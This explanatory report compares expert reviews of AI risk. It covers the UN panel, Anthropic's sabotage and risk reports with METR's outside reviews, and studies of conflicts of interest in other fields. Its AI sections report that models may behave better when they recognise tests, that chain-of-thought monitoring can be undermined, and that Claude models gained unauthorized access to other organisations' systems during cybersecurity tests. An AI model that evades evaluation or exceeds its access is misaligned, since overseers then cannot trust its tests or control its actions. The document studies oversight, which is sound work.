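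Salvaggio (2026) made a different criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, about how the panel defined AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel defined AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning anyone who designs them or sets their goals. Salvaggio argued that this makes AI seem to act by itself and lets developers escape responsibility. He blamed Bengio's focus on existential risk, and thought warnings about that risk amounted to free advertising for powerful products.

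The definition is as vague as he says, but the OECD itself had dropped the reference to human-defined objectives in 2023. Elsewhere in the UN report, the panel did hold developers responsible. It wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and that design and deployment decisions were the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion, a passage Salvaggio praised. At the launch, Bengio also said that people develop AI "under societal rules and incentives" and can change them. The advertising argument is weaker still, because official alarm can seriously harm companies. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for 18 days.

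The UN has answered some of the criticism about independence by saying that its staff do not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. This addresses one of the worries Tucker and colleagues raised, that governments might edit the text line by line, as they do with summaries of UN climate reports. But the disclosure rules let outsiders check little as long as the declarations are private.

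The UN panel is not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report either. Bengio helped lead both, and the panel adopted the report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. Two reports under the same chair should count as less than two separate opinions. Kahl adds that LawZero won a grant of up to £697,756 from a British government research program while Bengio sat on the program's advisory board. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants. Kahl accuses nobody of wrongdoing but asks who checks how one person's roles interact.

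### New evidence or new members?

New evidence probably explains most of the change since 2009. Selman stayed in the same profession but changed his mind because, he said, machines had started to perceive the world. Bengio, another insider, helped invent the methods behind current AI and began his public warnings only after ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought. The UN panel warned that nobody can guarantee control of AI, even though American technology companies employed four of its members.

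The International AI Safety Report offers a cleaner comparison, because Bengio chaired both editions under much the same remit. The report expressed somewhat more concern within 13 months, as AI agents improved and models got better at recognizing tests. The UN panel's language also became sharper between July and September, after the incident, but the September brief was about a break-in and was bound to sound more alarming than the July survey, which also covered farming and education.

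The same evidence did not persuade everyone. Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. If Britain had asked LeCun to choose the writers in 2023, the report would probably have been less alarming. Evidence changed opinion across the field, which surveys of AI researchers can measure better than a few famous names can, but conveners still decided whose views would lead the panels.

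The AAAI panel's members had already heard the warnings but discounted them, partly because outsiders made them. Adding a few members who took loss of control seriously might not have changed the verdict, since they had arguments but no working systems to point to. They would probably have objected to telling the public not to worry.

The panel's forecast has not failed outright. No intelligence explosion or large-scale loss of control has happened, and members never said what period their skepticism covered. Their advice to focus on nearer problems looks worse than the forecast. They also recommended research on verifying what complex systems will do, which was exactly what people would need, and in 2026 the UN panel still listed that problem as unsolved.

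### The panel records

| Fact | AAAI panel, 2008–09 | One Hundred Year Study, 2016 | International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 AI researchers, including a philosopher and a specialist in legal reasoning | 17 people, mostly AI researchers; five from the AAAI panel | Around 100 experts; the chair chose the writers | 40 people, mostly computer scientists; four employed by US technology companies |
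| Convener | The AAAI's president, Horvitz | Stanford, with an endowment from Horvitz and his wife | Governments at the Bletchley summit; Britain chose the chair | UN General Assembly |
| Remit | AI's effects on society, in the short and long term | Life in a typical North American city by 2030 | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects; no military uses or policy prescriptions |
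| Verdict on the hazard | Intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control unlikely | No imminent threat to humankind | Current systems unable to cause loss of control; early signs of the relevant abilities by 2026 | No reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems |
| Stated confidence | "Overall" skepticism, with no probabilities | High for the near future | Experts deeply divided about the coming years | High that guarantees are lacking; no prediction of catastrophe |
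| Action advised | Reassure the public; study how to verify systems' behavior | No general regulation of AI; more research and government expertise | None; it summarized evidence for governments | None, by mandate |
| What came later | Selman reported a change of opinion within about five years | AI advanced much faster after 2020, and later panels were more worried | The UN panel adopted some of its ideas and its chair | Critics questioned its independence, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest |

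## AI companies' own risk reports and their outside reviewers, 2025 to 2026

The UN panel judged AI as a whole. Since 2025, some AI companies have also published assessments of their own models, and Anthropic has let outsiders review several of its assessments. These reviews provide the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because the company and the reviewer assess the same claim within a few months of each other, using much of the same evidence. In most of the earlier episodes, insiders and outsiders answered different questions.

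The main reviewer has been METR, the nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they bill for use). METR is therefore close to an outside reviewer, but it needs the companies' permission to do the work.

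The comparison has other weaknesses. METR reads the company's conclusion before reaching its own, which may make the two more similar. Most of the evidence comes from one company and one reviewer, so five reviews are much less informative than five independent trials would be.

### A pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, requires a detailed argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, once a model reaches a certain level of ability. No model had reached that level by the summer of 2025, but Anthropic wrote such an argument for practice. That October, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later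 catastrophe. They called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because it described the existing risk without claiming that the risk met any particular target.

Anthropic first argued that Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the writing began, was too unreliable for long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable, dangerous goals. It then considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or distorting decisions in a major government. The three claims partly back one another up, so the conclusion could hold even if one proved weaker than Anthropic thought.

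METR began its official review on August 20. It received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the most useful exchange, which concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitoring this text for signs of trouble works less well if training has pushed the model to write what its trainers want to see. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The company had apparently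 misunderstood its own training and might well have published the mistake if nobody had asked.

METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, in case the answers misrepresented something, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into each new model.

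METR rated 16 claims in the report. It agreed with 14, including the main conclusions, and mostly agreed with the other two, about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It was more critical of the report's argument. It thought Anthropic had underestimated the chance that the model could tell when someone was testing it, put too much weight on the lack of suspicious reasoning, and failed to explain how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

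An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed some problems in the report and answered others in writing or conversation, and METR added some new ones. The drop from 23 issues to 12 is good evidence that the review improved the report. It also makes the published report a poor guide to how well Anthropic had judged the risk by itself, because the company had already revised the text in response to METR's criticism. For its next two reviews, METR published separate documents on the original and revised texts, and told readers to refer to the one on the original.

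Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the Stress-Testing team's review. According to Bowman and colleagues, they too endorsed the risk estimate but doubted some of the evidence and argument. Insiders who had not written the report reacted much as the outsiders did, although METR had seen a draft of the internal review. The main divide in the dispute over the American nanotechnology strategy was also between the people who had written a document and the people who had to find fault with it.

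### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted version of the report and other internal materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved better during Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognized that it was being tested. METR also identified mild misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

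METR added that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable to consider, but a few weeks without a major incident can rule out only fairly common disasters. Kent raised the same objection to relying on the Moon's survival as evidence of safety.

METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher. It covered another section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D in any field as very low. Drawing on further internal materials, METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

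Anthropic based much of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. A small sample makes it hard to rule something out. If a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a certain job and all 20 said no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If 14% would say yes, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

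Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was probably that the company's question focused on full automation. AI could speed up research substantially, and contribute to the same danger, long before it replaced researchers.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The insiders seem to have been right for poor reasons, as the Brookhaven physicists were about their particle collider. METR's verdict is reassuring about the model's safety but worrying about whether Anthropic could be trusted to judge it alone.

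### Anthropic raises its own rating

The next assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence might still support the old rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was noticeably less sure of it, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

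Anthropic became more worried about its own product, although no outside reviewer had told it that the old rating was too low. METR's earlier objections may still have had some influence. Anthropic now listed as a limitation of its assessment that models might have recognized tests more often than it believed, a point METR had argued in both of its sabotage reviews. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this was not an outside review.

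The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the company's report moderately encouraging, presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". One of the main reasons to have outside reviewers is to check whether that is true.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the report but had no other evidence from the company, so they could examine the report's reasoning but had to take its account of the facts largely on trust.

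### Two times as fast, or nearly

A second METR team had far more access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

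The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, because Anthropic had set itself a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with the increase plausibly due to AI rather than to extra computing power or other inputs.

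METR's main public measurement used an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

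METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. So whether the company had crossed its threshold could depend on how strictly one read the second condition, and on measurements too imprecise to separate 1.9 from 2.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly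 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The figure of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public version would probably have thought the company was comfortably below the threshold, while a reader of the private version would have known that it might already be over. The two sides differed mainly over how to describe the number, and an organization that must act when it reaches a threshold has a reason to describe itself as below it.

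In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

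Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report, went further and thought the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had just told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although its reviewer thought this might already have happened in the summer.

### What more access revealed

In April 2026, six people completed an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case. They spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with the developer. METR put in a roughly similar amount of work, a little over six person-months, but its reviewers were in a very different position, working at Anthropic for 11 weeks.

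People who have only a document can find contradictions, vague terms and conclusions that go beyond the evidence, which can be enough to show that an argument fails. Most of METR's criticisms of the staff survey in May were of this kind, and a careful reader could have made them from the questions and answers alone.

Reviewers with more access can find factual errors and differences between what a company says internally and what it tells the public. In 2025, a question METR asked about training led to the correction of an error that close reading would not have revealed. In 2026, METR's staff could compare the public and private accounts of the speedup.

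Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff collecting material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

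The fourth incident is relevant to METR's March review, in which METR was partly reassured by the model's clean record. The incident happened in testing, so it does not contradict the statement that people had used the public version without a major incident. But Anthropic had not yet discovered it in March, and the value of a clean record depends on how thorough the search for incidents was. In its first review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

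Greater access made METR more alarmed about the pace of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz had not expected them to be surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. In this case the insiders, who had better evidence, had been more worried than some well-informed outsiders.

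METR also reviewed several companies together in a pilot study in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and which examined the danger that AI agents would escape their developers' control inside the companies. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see unpublished evidence. METR sent each company a private report before it published a joint one. The companies could decide which of their secrets METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

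A joint review makes it harder for one company to punish reviewers for an unwelcome finding by withdrawing, because the others might stay and make its absence noticeable. It also makes readers less likely to mistake one company's habits for the industry's. But all four companies had volunteered, and one with something to hide could have declined.

### Evidence the public could not see

Anthropic let METR freely publish its broad conclusions about the speedup. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

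Safety is a better excuse than most for withholding these details. If the danger is that companies will speed up AI research faster than anyone can make it safe, instructions for speeding it up are dangerous too. But the details are also valuable trade secrets, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the decision to withhold them.

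METR had a right to tell readers when redactions affected its conclusions, and it used this right thoroughly, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the undisclosed evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers learn more from this than from unexplained redactions, but the public still has to accept METR's reading of ambiguous evidence.

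Redactions had been a much smaller problem in 2025. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its proposed redactions, and METR found them limited and reasonable. Only a few covered facts material to METR's assessment, and Anthropic agreed to summarize what it had left out.

METR's reasons for attributing the current acceleration mostly to AI were redacted, so outsiders have to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra's article tries to do this with a simple model. Progress comes from buying more computing power as well as from better algorithms, so she reasoned that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so labor would have to become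 four to nine times as productive. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guessed about ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12, which is encouragingly close to her estimate. But METR had warned in May about staff impressions of this kind, and she called her own estimate very uncertain. The hidden evidence might settle the question better than either estimate.

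A UK committee has asked for the report's full text. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, although he considered the redactions acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all.

### How independent was METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September 2026 to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

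METR has been fairly open about its ties. It disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research center with some of them. Gyges thought this understated the problem. Accountants are generally not allowed to audit people they have lived with or dated, and by that standard METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

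Anthropic's formal powers over outside reviews have varied. In 2025 a nondisclosure agreement let it examine METR's review before publication. METR thought this was reasonable given the secrets it had seen, and understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto the whole review. It did neither, and according to Jurkovic and colleagues, its comments led to small changes that did not affect their conclusions.

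Reviewers who know that a company can suppress their work or refuse to invite them back may choose milder words from the start, even if the company never does either. METR's statement that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's publication review is reassuring about the last few weeks of the process, but it cannot rule out that kind of earlier softening.

METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It said publicly in May that Anthropic had failed to support an important claim, and in November that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence would probably have put both more gently. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. It may have agreed because the risk was low, and nothing has happened since to suggest otherwise, but readers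 have not yet seen how METR and Anthropic would handle a disagreement about whether a model was safe to use.

METR could also be biased toward alarm. It exists to measure dangerous abilities in AI and would matter less if there were none, and many of its staff presumably joined because they were worried. Any such bias may partly offset the effect of its closeness to the companies, though there is no way to know by how much.

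Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators on October 15, 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and set conditions for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in the company they assess. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

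These terms deal with the veto, but the company still decides whom to invite and for how long. Working alongside company staff may also strengthen the social ties that worried Gyges. MacKenzie found it hard to criticize nuclear weapons scientists after accepting their hospitality, even though he did not have an office in their building.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from one of them, Apollo Research, describing its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

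The rule about employees is a serious restriction. Apollo can still use conversations to learn which documents to ask for, as outsiders often do, but an employee's warning that does not appear in the files would reach the public only if OpenAI agreed, or as a note that the company had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the project but pointed out that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

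### The records

METR's four verdicts on Anthropic's estimates of catastrophic risk:

| Fact | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Risk from automated research is low; speedup "not yet" a factor of two |
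| METR's access | Unredacted report, internal evidence, written answers and one employee interview | Unredacted report and other internal materials | Additional internal materials | Private report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Verdict on the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, because of evidence from elsewhere | Agreed that risk was low; early warning threshold plausibly crossed |
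| Verdict on the argument | Mostly adequate; 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 | Several supporting claims weak | Did not adequately support the conclusion | "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" |
| Action advised | Record incidents better and run more tests | Study whether models recognize tests | Improve the staff survey and report other evidence | Describe the speedup more informatively |
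| What came later | Anthropic changed some training practices | Anthropic found an earlier incident involving the model | Anthropic's August report was less sure that the risk was low | A UK committee asked for the full text of the redacted assessment |

Three other reviews, which differed in how much the reviewers could see:

| Fact | Google DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | METR's four-company report, 2026 | METR's misalignment review, October 2026 |
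|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six people, for about four person-months | METR staff | Three METR staff |
| Subject | The developer's argument that its system was safe enough | Danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low, up from very low |
| Access | Little contact with the developer | Internal models, their chains of thought and unpublished evidence | The internal version of the report and nothing else |
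| Main limit on the review | Few chances to question the developer | Companies chose which unpublished evidence METR could disclose | No way to check the company's facts; Anthropic held a veto, which it did not use |

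## What studies of many reviewers and experts found

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk claims only five times by November 2026, and most of the older technologies had only a handful of panels each. Researchers studying medicine, tobacco and crops have had far more cases to compare. Their evidence mostly concerns other hazards, but it bears on the same three expectations: people with a stake in a technology will find it safe, people close to it will have more doubts, and the question asked will affect the answer more than who gives it.

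A "stake" can mean taking a company's money or simply belonging to the field. Most of the statistics are about money.

### Who paid the reviewers

The largest effect comes from research on tobacco. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles and checked whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high for reviews by authors with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The interval is wide because only two of those reviews found harm, but even its lower end is a large effect.

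The reviews in this study can also be checked against a known answer, which is not true of most of the panels' judgments. Passive smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, so the reassuring reviews were wrong. The study's main weakness is that Barnes and Bero could not show that money changed anybody's mind. Tobacco companies sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, and some of those scientists might have written the same reviews without being paid.

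Tobacco was an extreme case. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical research, drew on 21 studies covering a wider range of products. Documents whose authors had financial ties were 1.26 times as likely to favor the drug or device discussed (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If half of the documents without ties were favorable, about 63% of those with ties would be. That estimate combines guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews, and none of the four showed a clear effect by itself. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents compared might also have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered.

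Research on genetically modified food is closer to the recombinant DNA debate. Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, examined 94 papers on the health risks or nutritional value of such food. Two investigators separately judged whether each paper's conclusions favored the product. A third, who did not know their judgments, recorded who had paid for the work and who employed the authors. All 41 papers with an author from industry were favorable. Of the 51 other papers with a clear result, 39 (76%) were favorable. If the authors' employer made no difference, the chance that none of the 12 unfavorable papers would have an author from industry would be about one in 2,300.

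Funding by itself made no detectable difference. Five of the six papers funded by a company with an interest in the result were favorable, compared with 29 of 37 others. But six papers are too few to show much, and 49 of the 94 papers did not declare any funding.

Diels and colleagues classed employment as a "professional" conflict rather than a financial one, but an employee of a company that sells a seed has money at stake too. Many of the authors outside industry presumably belonged to the same scientific fields as those inside it, so the comparison is between employers rather than fields. The favorable papers may also have been right, unlike the tobacco reviews, since a company that properly tests a safe product should get a favorable result every time. But a company might also publish only the tests that went well.

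Only one of the studies Cochrane found tested the effect of belonging to a specialty, using 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval was 0.92 to 4.77, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. Radiologists also earn part of their living from screening, so the study doesn't separate the effect of specialty from that of financial interest. The first expectation has good support where reviewers have financial ties, but researchers have barely tested whether practitioners without such ties also lean toward reassurance.

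### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Members with and without ties to a company hear the same presentations and answer the same question, so different assignments can't explain differences in their votes. The comparisons between whole panels can't rule out that explanation.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the company sponsoring the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, the chances for these two groups would be 60% and 83%. Members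 with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no statistically significant difference in voting from members without ties.

So which companies pay a panel member seems to matter more than whether any do. A consultant to every company in a market gains little when one of them wins approval. This is less reassuring when a panel judges a whole technology. A computer scientist with ties to four rival AI companies may have no reason to favor one company's model, but all four would benefit from a finding that AI in general is safe.

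Pham-Kanter could not assign financial ties at random, and a company tends to invite people who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board. Some of the gap may therefore reflect opinions that members held before the company paid them.

Cooper and Riskind later studied the same committees in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019). Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. A definition that mixes exclusive ties with ties to several companies would weaken the pattern Pham-Kanter found, but would not by itself reverse it.

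Cooper and Riskind found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as their expertise, drove their votes. They also found that after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and members voted for approval more often. This may be because members who know less about a disease find fewer faults in a company's case, but the drugs under review may also have changed around the same time.

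Adding members of the public does not guarantee independence either. Each committee normally has a patient representative and a consumer representative. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether representatives with these ties voted differently from those without them.

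### Conflicts on the National Academies' committees

Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, searched patents, journal disclosures and résumés for interests that the 20 members of a US National Academies committee had held from 2012 onward. The committee had reported on genetically engineered crops in 2016. Krimsky was the historian who had served on the Cambridge review board in the 1970s, and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against such crops.

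Six members of the Academies' committee had financial conflicts. Five had received research money from companies with an interest in the subject, and five had patents or patent applications on it. The Academies' report disclosed none of these conflicts, and the committee wrote that it had identified none among its members. Every conflict that Krimsky and Schwab counted favored the use of engineered crops. The Academies had also accepted donations from Monsanto, DuPont and Dow.

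This is good evidence that the Academies disclosed too little. It doesn't show that members' interests affected the report, because Krimsky and Schwab had no second committee for comparison and did not try to link those interests to what the members wrote.

An earlier and larger count had the same limitation. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, examined 320 experts on 21 Academies committees and found that at least 56, or 18%, had recent financial ties to a relevant company or industry. According to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, a co-author of the investigation acknowledged that it had found no evidence that the ties had altered any conclusions, but he wondered whether the ties made committees "less bold". Readers cannot test that from the published reports, which do not show what a different committee would have written.

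Krimsky and Schwab also noticed that the six members with conflicts supplied all of the crop committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. They suspected these members had written whole chapters. A ban on conflicts might have deprived the committee of that knowledge, as it did at the FDA, unless the Academies could have found equally qualified people without patents or company grants. That could be difficult in a field where most leading scientists have both.

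### Makers, toxicologists and regulators

Surveys of experts can test the effect of closeness to a field more directly, because people who do different jobs answer the same questions. These surveys have often covered nanotechnology. In 2007, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared the views of 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers with those of 1,015 members of the public. About 30% of the scientists were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public. The scientists also worried somewhat more about pollution, while the public worried more about losing privacy and jobs.

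On health and pollution, this result supports the idea that people who work closely with a technology are more likely to doubt its safety. But most Americans had barely heard of nanotechnology, which may be why they worried less. The survey also treated the scientists as a single group, although some made the materials and others studied their effects on living things.

In 2007, Maria Powell interviewed 20 scientists who either developed nanomaterials or studied their effects on health and the environment. The developers tended to say that the risks were neither new nor very serious. Those who studied the effects were more inclined to see new risks and deep uncertainty. Twenty interviews are too few to measure the size of this difference.

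For *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues surveyed 404 experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. Of these, 180 developed nanomaterials, 121 studied the materials' effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked for government agencies, mostly on regulation.

| Answer | Developers | Health and environmental scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
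| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits outweigh risks, greatly or somewhat | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

The experts also rated the risks of 14 situations, such as handling nanomaterials at work or using them in cosmetics. The three groups ranked the situations in much the same order, but the developers gave the lowest ratings and the regulators the highest. On an index of all 14, the average regulator scored about half a standard deviation above the average developer. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen regulator would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

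This modestly supports the first expectation. An expert's group explained only about 4% of the variation in the index, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once Beaudrie and colleagues allowed for gender and scientific discipline. Experts' attitudes explained much more. Those who saw other technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides as risky, who thought the risks of nanomaterials were new, or who preferred precaution also saw more danger in nanotechnology. A model with all of these factors explained 39% of the variation.

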